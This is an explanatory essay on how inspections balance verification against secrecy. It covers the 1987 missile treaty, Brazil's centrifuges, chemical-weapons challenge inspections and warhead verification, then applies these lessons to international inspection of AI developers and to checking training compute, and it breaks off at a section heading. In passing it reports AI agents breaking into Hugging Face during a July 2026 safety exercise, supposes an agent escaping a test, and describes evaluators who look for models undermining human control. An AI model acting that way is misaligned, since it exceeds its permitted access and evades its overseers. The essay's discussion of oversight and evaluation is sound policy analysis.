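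On 25 August 1987 American negotiators presented a much smaller verification plan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reports two reasons officials gave for the change. The State Department denied any softening and said that a total ban, which Gorbachev had accepted the month before in place of leaving each side 100 warheads, was easier to police. Other officials said the new plan removed provisions that Moscow could have used for spying, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned that the Soviets might use inspections to acquire unrelated American technology.

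The State Department was partly right, since under a total ban a single missile in the open proves a violation. But a total ban does not make a hidden missile easier to find, so it cannot fully explain why Washington gave up the right to search anywhere. Major General William Burns, the head of the US arms control agency, gave Congress the other reason in 1988, saying that inspections anywhere at any time would unnecessarily put American security interests at risk.

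The August plan also left out an earlier idea of stationing inspectors at missile factories, because the factories were expected to close. But the Votkinsk plant, in a closed city in the Urals, was going to keep operating. It had made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, so the United States needed a way to rule out an SS-20 without opening every canister.

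The final treaty solved this by keeping the inspectors outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 Americans could live at Votkinsk for as long as 13 years, patrol the perimeter and watch the exits day and night, but they could not enter the plant. They were interested only in vehicles large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. When a railcar of that size came out, they measured it and checked whether it contained a missile. If it did, a cable pulled the car through a building with an X-ray machine called CargoScan.

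CargoScan measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. This stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart without opening the canister or seeing how the stage worked. To deter the Soviets from hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister, the treaty also let inspectors choose a missile at random eight times a year and look inside its opened canister.

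The Soviet Union still gave up some information about the SS-25. By counting every missile that left Votkinsk, inspectors could tell how many the plant was making, and eight times a year they saw part of one. The Soviet Union accepted this in exchange for similar rights in the United States, where its inspectors watched the gates of a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. A senior American official told the Los Angeles Times (*San Diego Plant Apparently Included*, 1987) that until the last minutes of the talks the Soviets had thought Washington was bluffing about opening its own plants.

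Accounts differ on who suggested the sensor. Coe and Vaynman credit the Americans, because the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory in late 1983 for ways to monitor factory gates, and Sandia later built a full-scale demonstration site. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page, Soviet negotiators in Geneva proposed letting inspectors use such devices. Both accounts could be true, in which case the host state offered to let inspectors use a technology its rival had developed.

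### What the missile treaty left uncovered

The treaty also allowed short-notice inspections, but only at places that had been connected with the banned missiles. The American side had 25 such places, 13 in the United States and the rest in Europe, and the Soviet side had about 110. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* to the Senate, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, describes these inspections as designed to protect forces and facilities outside the treaty. Inspectors therefore could not search an unrelated warehouse for a hidden missile, and American officials understood that Moscow could get away with some violations.

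Satellites covered part of this gap. At SS-25 bases where no SS-20 had ever been stationed, the Soviets agreed to roll their missiles into the open within a few hours of a request, so American satellites could photograph them. This let the United States check the bases without sending inspectors who might look at other things.

Inspectors who did visit a site could still learn more than they were there to check. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* describes an aerospace complex in San Diego where only a few buildings made launchers for banned cruise missiles, but all were open to inspection. It also repeats a Soviet defector's story that earlier visitors to American aircraft plants had worn adhesive soles to collect metal filings, which revealed the alloys in use. One American official assumed that each side would try to see what it shouldn't. The declarations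 that came with the treaty also gave information away. In them, the Soviets disclosed 82 operational launchers for their shorter-range missiles, more than the 10 to 30 that American intelligence had estimated.

The sensor, CargoScan, caused a serious dispute. It was ready by early 1990, but Soviet officials then objected to its magnetic tapes, operating procedures and X-ray safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), they wanted to make sure it photographed no more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions. On 1 March the Americans asked to scan a railcar and the Soviets refused. The Americans watched the car for more than a week while the two governments argued. The Soviets then moved it out, followed by two more, without allowing any of them to be scanned.

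Inspectors checked all three cars with the older methods, so the chance that an SS-20 slipped out was small. Secretary of State James Baker still protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the experts spent five days on the procedures and agreed to changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the measurement. The scanner was working by the end of March. The Soviets later complained that some of its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

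The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of developing and fielding a banned missile. This does not show that the inspections had failed, because the right to inspect had expired in 2001. Coe and Vaynman treat the treaty as a deal that redesigned inspections made possible. Soviet leaders had also become less afraid of inspections by the time of the deal, so the redesign does not fully explain it.

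### Screens around Brazil's centrifuges

Brazil wanted to protect an industrial secret at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, where it was building a plant to enrich uranium for its nuclear power stations. The plant's centrifuges were, by Brazil's description, its own novel design. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the isotopes, and the bearings that hold the rotor affect how well it runs. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil said its machines had two magnetic bearings instead of one and that this gave it a commercial advantage.

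In early 2004 IAEA inspectors arrived to find parts of the Brazilian plant and its equipment covered. They had to establish that nobody would divert uranium from the plant to weapons. Brazil argued that it could prove this without disclosing every detail of its process. *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* reports that Brazil offered to let the inspectors test the surroundings and the uranium entering and leaving the centrifuges, and quotes a senior diplomat as feeling "almost offended" by the suspicion. The foreign ministry pointed out that Brazil had complied with international safeguards since 1994 (Agência Brasil, 2004).

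Measuring the uranium that goes in and comes out is useful, but every measurement has some error, and in a plant that processes many tonnes, a small percentage can be a significant amount. Measuring also can't reveal uranium that the operator secretly feeds in through a pipe the inspectors don't know about. The IAEA therefore wanted to see the equipment. Brazil was worried partly because inspectors could arrive with two hours' notice, which it thought was too short to cover the sensitive parts before each visit.

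That October Brazil agreed to show the pipes and valves but kept the other parts of the centrifuges behind panels. Three inspectors spent 19 October at the plant to find out whether they could inspect it under these conditions. The head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission told reporters that the visit would let the inspectors say whether the plant matched the blueprints Brazil had sent, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). The inspectors returned on 16 November to confirm what Brazil had told them about the next steps towards enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). The compromise apparently allowed Brazil to screen the bearings in the first part of the plant, which opened in May 2006.

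Pipes and valves show how the gas moves from one centrifuge to the next. An inspector who can follow them has a good chance of noticing an extra outlet, or a change that would let the plant enrich uranium further than Brazil had declared. Seeing the bearings would help a competitor much more than it would help the IAEA. But the inspectors gave up some evidence of how much uranium the plant could enrich, because they couldn't see the size and construction of the centrifuges.

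They also gave up the chance to see where the design came from. In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, the Wisconsin Project doubts that Brazil feared the IAEA would leak industrial secrets, and suspects that it was hiding the origin of its centrifuges. In 1996 Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge company, whom Germany wanted to prosecute for selling blueprints to Iraq. The Wisconsin Project says there is evidence that he and other experts had helped Brazil too.

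The suspicion is plausible, but the arrest does not prove it, and a copied design would not mean that Brazil was diverting uranium. The agency could accept the panels without deciding which explanation was true, as long as inspectors could still see enough to get the evidence they needed about the uranium.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The compromise at Resende took months and applied to a single plant, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets general rules in advance. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can request a challenge inspection of a site on the other's territory, even an undeclared one. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would send the team. Such inspections come close to the "anywhere" inspections that Washington abandoned in 1987, but managed access makes them more tolerable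 by letting the host state cover or withhold secrets if it proves its compliance in another way.

The rules appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The team may not include citizens of the accusing state or the host state, though the accuser may name an observer. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team enters the country. It can argue about where the boundary of the site runs, and it can point out equipment, documents or areas that it regards as sensitive and irrelevant. It must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival. Before and during the visit, the host may do any of the following:

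1. Remove sensitive papers from offices.
2. Cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment.
3. Cover individual pieces of sensitive equipment, such as computers or electronic systems.
4. Log off computers and turn off devices that show data.
5. Limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists or the products those chemicals break down into.
6. Let the inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. The same method can apply to rooms and contents inside a sensitive building.
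7. In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

The limit on samples is a simple kind of information barrier, a device or procedure that measures something secret and shows the inspector only what both sides agreed to reveal. A full chemical analysis of a swab from a military plant might identify a new explosive or a coating for stealth aircraft. With the limit, inspectors learn only whether a listed chemical is present. Without it, a host might protect itself more crudely. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that when an international team visited the Soviet chemical depot at Shikhany, the Soviets had painted the walls, repaved the roads and brushed the ground to keep anyone from taking samples.

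Random choice works because the host does not know in advance which buildings it will have to open. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter any five. If one building contains forbidden work, they have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. If four do, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 72 per cent. The method is better at exposing a large operation than a single small laboratory. In either case, the host keeps 15 buildings closed.

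A host that gives inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation by other means. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The convention allows the host to take measures to protect national security, but not to use this right to conceal a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable. They may not look for or record information clearly unrelated to the accusation, or keep irrelevant material.

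The host and the inspectors may disagree about whether the host has made "every reasonable effort". The time limits also give a cheating host up to five days between learning the location and letting the inspectors in. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must begin recording all vehicles leaving the site, which makes it harder to remove evidence. The inspectors take over this monitoring when they reach the site. They can check departing vehicles, subject to managed access, but they may not search people or private passenger cars. Someone could therefore carry out documents or a small sample, but could not remove a production line this way.

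Nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute, because no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's staff must still be ready for one, and a July 2025 report on their readiness refers to members' earlier requests for improvement (OPCW (2025)). States may have been reluctant to make a public accusation in case inspectors found nothing. They may also have doubted that the accused would cooperate.

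The United States itself did not fully trust managed access. Congress's 1998 law implementing the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception. Congress wanted this power even though the American agencies that had objected in 1984 to opening sensitive sites had already gained a set of protective rules.

### Showing a warhead without revealing its design

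Covers and closed doors work when the secret is separate from what inspectors need to check, but they are little use for a nuclear warhead, whose design is itself the secret. If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each sealed container held a real one. Otherwise a state could hand over dummies and keep its weapons.

A detailed measurement of the radiation from a warhead would be hard to fake, but it could also reveal the amount, composition and arrangement of the nuclear material inside. Inspectors could pass that information to a rival, or to a country that wants nuclear weapons but has none.

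Engineers have tried to solve this with information barriers. A detector and a small computer sit in a closed box, take the measurement and turn on a green or a red light. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system for plutonium from dismantled weapons, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. The box would check whether the container held plutonium, whether it was the kind used in weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. An inspector who saw three green lights would not learn the exact amount or composition.

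One weakness is that a lump of weapons plutonium would pass the same test even if it had never been part of a warhead. A box can instead compare each item with a stored measurement of a genuine warhead, but then the box contains secret information about that warhead.

Either way, both sides have to trust the device. The host state fears that it might store or transmit the full measurement. The inspectors fear that it has a hidden switch that turns the light green for a dummy warhead. Each would like to take the device apart after use, but once it has measured a warhead, the host won't let it leave. UNSCOM's camera relays reportedly contained antennas, which is a reason to take the host's fear seriously.

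One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors randomly choose one to measure the warhead and others to take home and examine. Britain and Norway, which began working together on verification in 2007, jointly designed an information barrier so that neither had to accept the other's machine. Random choice can expose tampering with a single box, but it does not help against a flaw in the shared design or in a commercial chip that affects every copy.

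Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried an unusual solution to that problem in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in home computers such as the Apple II. The processor is simple enough for specialists to examine in detail, and its makers had no reason to hide anything in it for a weapons inspection decades later.

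### Cancelling the secret before the inspector looks

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a different approach in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Inspectors would never record the secret measurement, so no box would have to hide it. The term "zero-knowledge" comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Some proposals for checking AI computing borrow the idea.

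The method compares each item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A machine fires neutrons at the item, and a grid of detectors behind it counts those that get through. These counts would normally form an image of the item's inside. But before the test, the host privately loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. The invented figures below show this for four detectors and a total of 100.

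| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Detector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count (secret) | 70 | 30 | 55 | 10 |
| Added by a genuine warhead (secret) | 30 | 70 | 45 | 90 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Added by a dummy with some metal missing | 30 | 70 | 65 | 90 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **100** | **100** | **120** | **100** |

A genuine warhead produces four identical numbers, which the inspector could have predicted. The dummy lets more neutrons through at the third detector, which shows that it is a fake. The inspector also learns something about how the dummy differs from a real warhead, so the method protects an honest host's secrets but not necessarily a cheating host's. Even an honest host must position the warhead carefully, because a small error would spoil the match and could reveal part of the warhead's shape.

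The host could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the dummy. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the item under test. If the host has made one set for the dummy, there is an even chance that the inspector will put that set behind the reference warhead, and both totals will then be wrong. Over five tests, each with new detectors, the host has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 per cent, of guessing right every time.

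Random variation could still reveal the secret. Neutron counts typically vary between tests by about the square root of the average count. If the host loaded exactly 70 into the first detector, only the 30 neutrons from the warhead would vary, by about 5 or 6. The total in the fourth detector, with 90 neutrons from the warhead, would vary by 9 or 10. An inspector who saw many totals could work out the secret from this difference. The starting counts must therefore vary in the same way, which they do if the host produces them with neutrons. Every total then varies by about 10, whatever share of it came from the warhead.

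These variations also mean that a real test needs far more neutrons than the table shows. A genuine warhead could occasionally produce a total of 120 by chance. If all the counts were a hundred times larger, the dummy would produce 12,000 instead of the genuine warhead's 10,000, while chance would change the total by only about 100 either way.

The detectors can work without electronics, so there is no memory chip in which to hide a copy of the image. They contain tiny drops of liquid in a gel, and a neutron that hits a drop can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so the host can add some before the test and the inspector can count the total afterwards.

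### From calculations to experiments

Calculations in the 2014 proposal showed that the method could detect missing material in an unclassified test object. Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested it in an experiment, described in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016). They arranged aluminium and steel cubes in patterns, fired neutrons through them and used bubble detectors to compare the results. The system could identify matching objects without revealing their shape or composition.

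Fast neutrons passing through an object don't distinguish well between isotopes of the same element, so a dummy made with uranium or plutonium that is useless for weapons might pass as a warhead. Partly for this reason, the 2014 proposal also measured neutrons that the item itself emits. Scott Kemp and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested a more direct test in *Physical Cryptographic Verification of Nuclear Warheads* (2016). It uses high-energy photons, which particular isotopes absorb and re-emit at characteristic energies. The photons then strike a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts only the host knows. The inspector sees only the combined signal of warhead and foil and cannot separate the two.

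Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian tested this in 2018 with stand-ins for warheads. The "genuine" objects contained depleted uranium, and the hoaxes had lead in place of some or all of it. The combined signals differed enough to expose the hoaxes in measuring times the team considered realistic. Unlike the bubble-detector method, this one needs electronic detectors, but they record a signal that the foil has already disguised, so the inspector can examine the data and equipment more freely. The host still has to be sure that nobody can measure the foil separately.

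Neither experiment used a real warhead, and experimenters can control alignment and timing better in a laboratory than inspectors could at a weapons depot. Both methods also prove only that two objects are alike, so if the reference warhead is a dummy, identical dummies will pass.

The inspectors therefore need a reference warhead they can trust without looking inside it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest taking one from a randomly chosen missile in service. A state would take a great risk by putting dummies on the missiles it relies on to deter an attack, especially if it did not know which missile the inspectors would choose. The argument is reasonable but depends on how soon the inspectors can reach the missile, because a host with enough warning could replace the warhead. Seals and cameras would then have to guard the reference for as long as the agreement lasted, and the inspectors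 would need another reference for each type of warhead.

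## What an inspector could learn inside an AI developer

An agreement between states on AI might limit how much computing goes into a single model, or forbid some ways of training one. Inspectors would then have to find out what a developer's computers had been used for, and much of the evidence is information that a competitor would pay for. Warhead inspections raise a similar problem, but a developer's secrets are spread across its buildings, its files and the memories of its staff, rather than held in one object in one container.

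Most of these secrets concern training. A developer runs a program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the program adjusts the model's weights until the model does well on its training data. The weights are the finished product, and the unpublished parts of the code and data used to produce them are called algorithmic secrets.

### What each level of access exposes

| Access to | What inspectors could check | What a rival state could use |
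|---|---|---|
| Building and power supply | Whether a large computing site exists, and roughly how large | Layout of transformers, cooling and guards, for an attack or sabotage |
| Chip counts | The most computing the developer could have done | The host state's total capacity and its suppliers |
| Workload logs | How many chips worked together, and for how long | Size and timing of the next model; how the developer divides its computing |
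| Training code | Whether the developer uses a forbidden method | Methods to copy; software flaws that help hackers |
| Training data | Whether the model learned from forbidden material | Sources, filters and exercises to copy; customers' private data |
| Model weights | What the finished model can do | A working copy, without the cost of training |
| Interviews with researchers | Whether the records are complete | Failed experiments, future plans, and names of people to recruit |

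Outsiders can already learn a lot about a site from satellite images and its electricity use. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, uses 1.5 kilowatts, a site that draws 150 megawatts has about 100,000 chips. An inspector would also learn what can't be seen from outside, such as which transformers feed which hall. An enemy could use that information to choose targets, as Iran fears with its nuclear plants.

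A chip count could reveal sensitive information about a state that is keeping the agreement. Suppose a Chinese data centre holds chips that American export controls forbid it to buy. Counting and identifying them could help Washington trace the smugglers, so China would have a reason to refuse inspectors even if the data centre's owner had never trained a forbidden model.

Workload logs are more revealing. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, performs about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. Inspectors would need this figure to enforce a cap on computing, but a rival could compare it with the finished model's performance. If the developer had matched its competitors with a third of their computing, the rival would know that its methods were better and worth stealing. The logs would expose a hidden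 weakness if the developer had needed three times as much, as an inspection of British stocks would have done in 1932. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot publish.

Training code and data would let a rival with enough chips repeat the training process. With the weights, the rival could skip that process, run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train, remove the safeguards with a little further training, and use the model for hacking or weapons research. An inspector who may only question the model learns much less, although a rival could train an imitation on a large number of its answers.

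Inspectors would want to interview researchers because a developer can leave a forbidden training run out of its logs, and a researcher might contradict the records. The same researcher might also mention promising ideas that had failed, which the finished code does not show.

### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes. If all data leaving the building had to pass through a channel that carries 1,000 bytes a second, the weights would take a billion seconds to send, or about 32 years. A memo of 30,000 bytes, roughly ten pages, can describe a training method and would take 30 seconds to send.

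The weights are safe only while the channel is slow. At a million bytes a second, a trillion bytes of weights would take less than 12 days to copy out. That much data also fits on a pocket-sized drive, so guards would have to search visitors for storage devices.

The host could hold back the ten-page memo for 32 years by narrowing the channel further, to one byte every nine hours, but an inspection report of the same length would take just as long to get out. Since a limit on volume cannot be used to distinguish a report from a memo, somebody has to read whatever leaves. Even then, an inspector who has understood the method can remember it.

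A rival may learn something useful from much less information than a memo contains. Suppose a developer has tried 16 ways of training a model to reason, and only one works. Four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. Without them, a rival testing the methods in random order would need eight or nine attempts on average to find the one that works, and each attempt might take a lot of computing power.

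Stolen weights are also easier to trace than stolen methods. A transfer of a trillion bytes should show up in network records, and a stolen model may be recognizable because its answers resemble the original's. A state that adopts a stolen method can claim that its own researchers thought of it, and the claim may be true, since developers often reach the same ideas independently. Independent discovery also limits how long a method stays valuable, as do publication and staff who change jobs.

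Whether stolen model weights or a stolen training method would do more damage depends on who steals them. A state with few chips could run the weights immediately but might lack the computing power to apply the method. A state with many chips would probably gain more from the method, because it could keep using it after the stolen model was out of date.

Developers already try to keep such information from their competitors. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions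 hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

A company has commercial reasons to redact too much, so the redactions do not prove that the material would have helped a competitor. But nobody was accusing Anthropic of breaking a treaty. If a developer withholds evidence from the public for fear of helping competitors even without such an accusation, a similar objection to foreign inspectors could well be sincere.

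### Where AI falls on Vaynman and Volpe's two measures

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe ask why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. They compare 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, they will see a great deal else in the process. The transparency-security trade-off should therefore be worst for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used.

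| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Aircraft and warships: states limit inspections, but also need less from them |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections and can accept them | Drones, cyber weapons, space technology: almost no agreements |

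Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone", and general-purpose AI seems to belong there. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find them for an attacker. A technology's physical appearance and the way it is developed help observers tell its uses apart, but military and civilian models are both files of numbers, and one training run can produce the starting point for both. AI also has a very wide range of uses. A data centre might serve hospitals, banks and an army at the same time, and logs of all its work would reveal information about all of them.

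The prediction is less bleak for some agreements. If states capped the computing used to train every model, inspectors would only have to measure the size of each training run, not determine whether it was military or civilian. The 1987 missile treaty was similarly easier to police because it banned a whole class of missiles.

Training the largest models is also much less common than using them, because it takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. In this respect, it looks more like nuclear technology, where states have accepted intrusive inspections. But Vaynman and Volpe think nuclear inspections are tolerable because they reveal little about a state's other weapons and industries. In AI, the training run under inspection contains the most valuable secrets, so the rarity of such training gives the host less protection.

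Vaynman and Volpe hold politics and other influences constant, and do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree. By their measures, an AI agreement would be unusually hard to verify safely, but not impossible.

### The outsiders whom developers already admit

During a safety exercise in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. That September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors or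 evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun an arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish without the company's approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR may question those redactions in public.

Two versions of the same Reuters story differ on how Anthropic protects its model's architecture, meaning how the model's parts fit together. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the evaluators may not see it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead lists certain architecture details among the things that Anthropic can keep out of METR's published findings. In both versions, Anthropic guards an algorithmic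 secret more closely than most of what METR's staff may read.

Other evaluators have less access to Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter.

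OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR and three research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. They may also talk to researchers, according to the company's announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but no evaluator has unlimited access to all of this.

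- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. OpenAI can withhold material to protect intellectual property. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, they must involve the company before any substantial conversation.
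- **METR** is to study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It may test checkpoints from that run and read records of what the model did.
- **Transluce** has six weeks from early December. Its staff may use a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and read the models' written reasoning. They may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that this is not comparable to an employee's access.
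- **Goodfire** analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

The evaluators remain employees of their own organisations. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it office space. But each Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

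Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time, and that they may ask to speak to other employees. Her complaint is reasonable if the aim is to find what a company has overlooked, but messages between researchers would also contain many of the methods OpenAI wants to protect.

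### Why a rival state's inspectors are a different matter

If a domestic evaluator breaks a confidentiality agreement, the developer can sue it or end the access on which its work depends, so the evaluator has reason to be careful. METR (2026) describes background checks on new staff and training in which colleagues press them with awkward questions to see whether they let anything slip. METR also restricts sensitive projects so that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers.

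These precautions suit people who want to keep a secret. A rival state may order its inspector to report everything he learns, much as Washington debriefed the Americans on UNSCOM's teams. Once he left the developer's country, its courts could not reach him. Unlike most evaluators, a rival state also has developers who could use his information to improve competing models.

The rival would have little reason to rely on a domestic evaluator. Chinese officials would be reading a report by Americans whom an American company had let in, and the company could remove evidence from that report. They would also want to know about computing that the company had never shown its evaluators, or that the army was doing elsewhere.

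In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. A rival state would want assurance close to that level, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. The scale also covers only companies, so even an audit at the highest level would not reveal a secret government project elsewhere.

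The amount of material to review would make foreign inspections even harder. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, saying that the agents' results were often wrong or lacked key details. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Greenblatt was criticising his own team's tools. A rival's inspectors would probably need such tools too, and the host would have to give an untrusted program access to its files.

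A domestic evaluator therefore puts fewer secrets at risk than a rival's own inspectors would, but gives the rival little of the reassurance those inspectors would provide. Some technical proposals are meant to avoid this choice by letting a rival check a developer's computing without reading the work itself.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but their public descriptions of the talks do not mention inspections. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a dialogue after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts, each of which provides for an exchange of views on risks and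 benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the work had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange could help each country test its own models, but it would not let either check the other's.

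Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents rather than a broad agreement on AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations allowed. He thought the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, and that this made both sides wary of cooperation.

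Even a warning about an incident could give secrets away. A government that reported that an AI agent had escaped from a test would probably have to reveal something about the agent's abilities and how the developer had been monitoring it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

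## Checking AI computing without seeing the work

Inspectors who enforce a cap on training need to know how many chips a developer used, for how long, and whether those chips were training a model or only running a finished one. They don't need to understand the code. But this information is in the developer's own logs, and a developer that had broken the cap would falsify them. Engineers have therefore proposed ways to check the logs against the underlying code and data without revealing either to the inspectors.

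### From declaration to verdict

The proposals differ in detail, but most follow roughly this procedure:

1. The host state declares its AI chips, and inspectors count them.
2. As the chips work, the host keeps complete records and gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each one.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the commitments at random.
4. The host feeds the matching records into a sealed facility, where computers repeat the work and compare the results.
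5. The facility releases a verdict and nothing else.

The commitment is a hash, a short string, often of 32 bytes, computed from a record of any length. Anyone who has the record can recompute the string, but nobody can practically reconstruct the record from the string or find a second record with the same string. The inspectors can therefore hold millions of hashes without reading any of the developer's work, and the host cannot change a record later without detection. The host must hand over the hashes before it learns which ones the inspectors will pick. Otherwise it could falsify only the records they would not check.

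A long training run is too big to repeat in full, so the sealed facility would repeat short pieces of it. For each piece, it would start from one saved copy of the weights, apply the recorded data and check that the result matches the next saved copy. Suppose 100,000 chips train a model for 90 days and the developer saves the weights 9,000 times, or about every 14 minutes. A sealed facility with 1,000 chips would need roughly a day to repeat one piece and 300 days to repeat 300. If the developer saved the weights a hundred times as often, the facility could finish 300 pieces in three days. But the developer would then have to store 900,000 copies, or 900,000 terabytes for a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

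### How much a random sample can show

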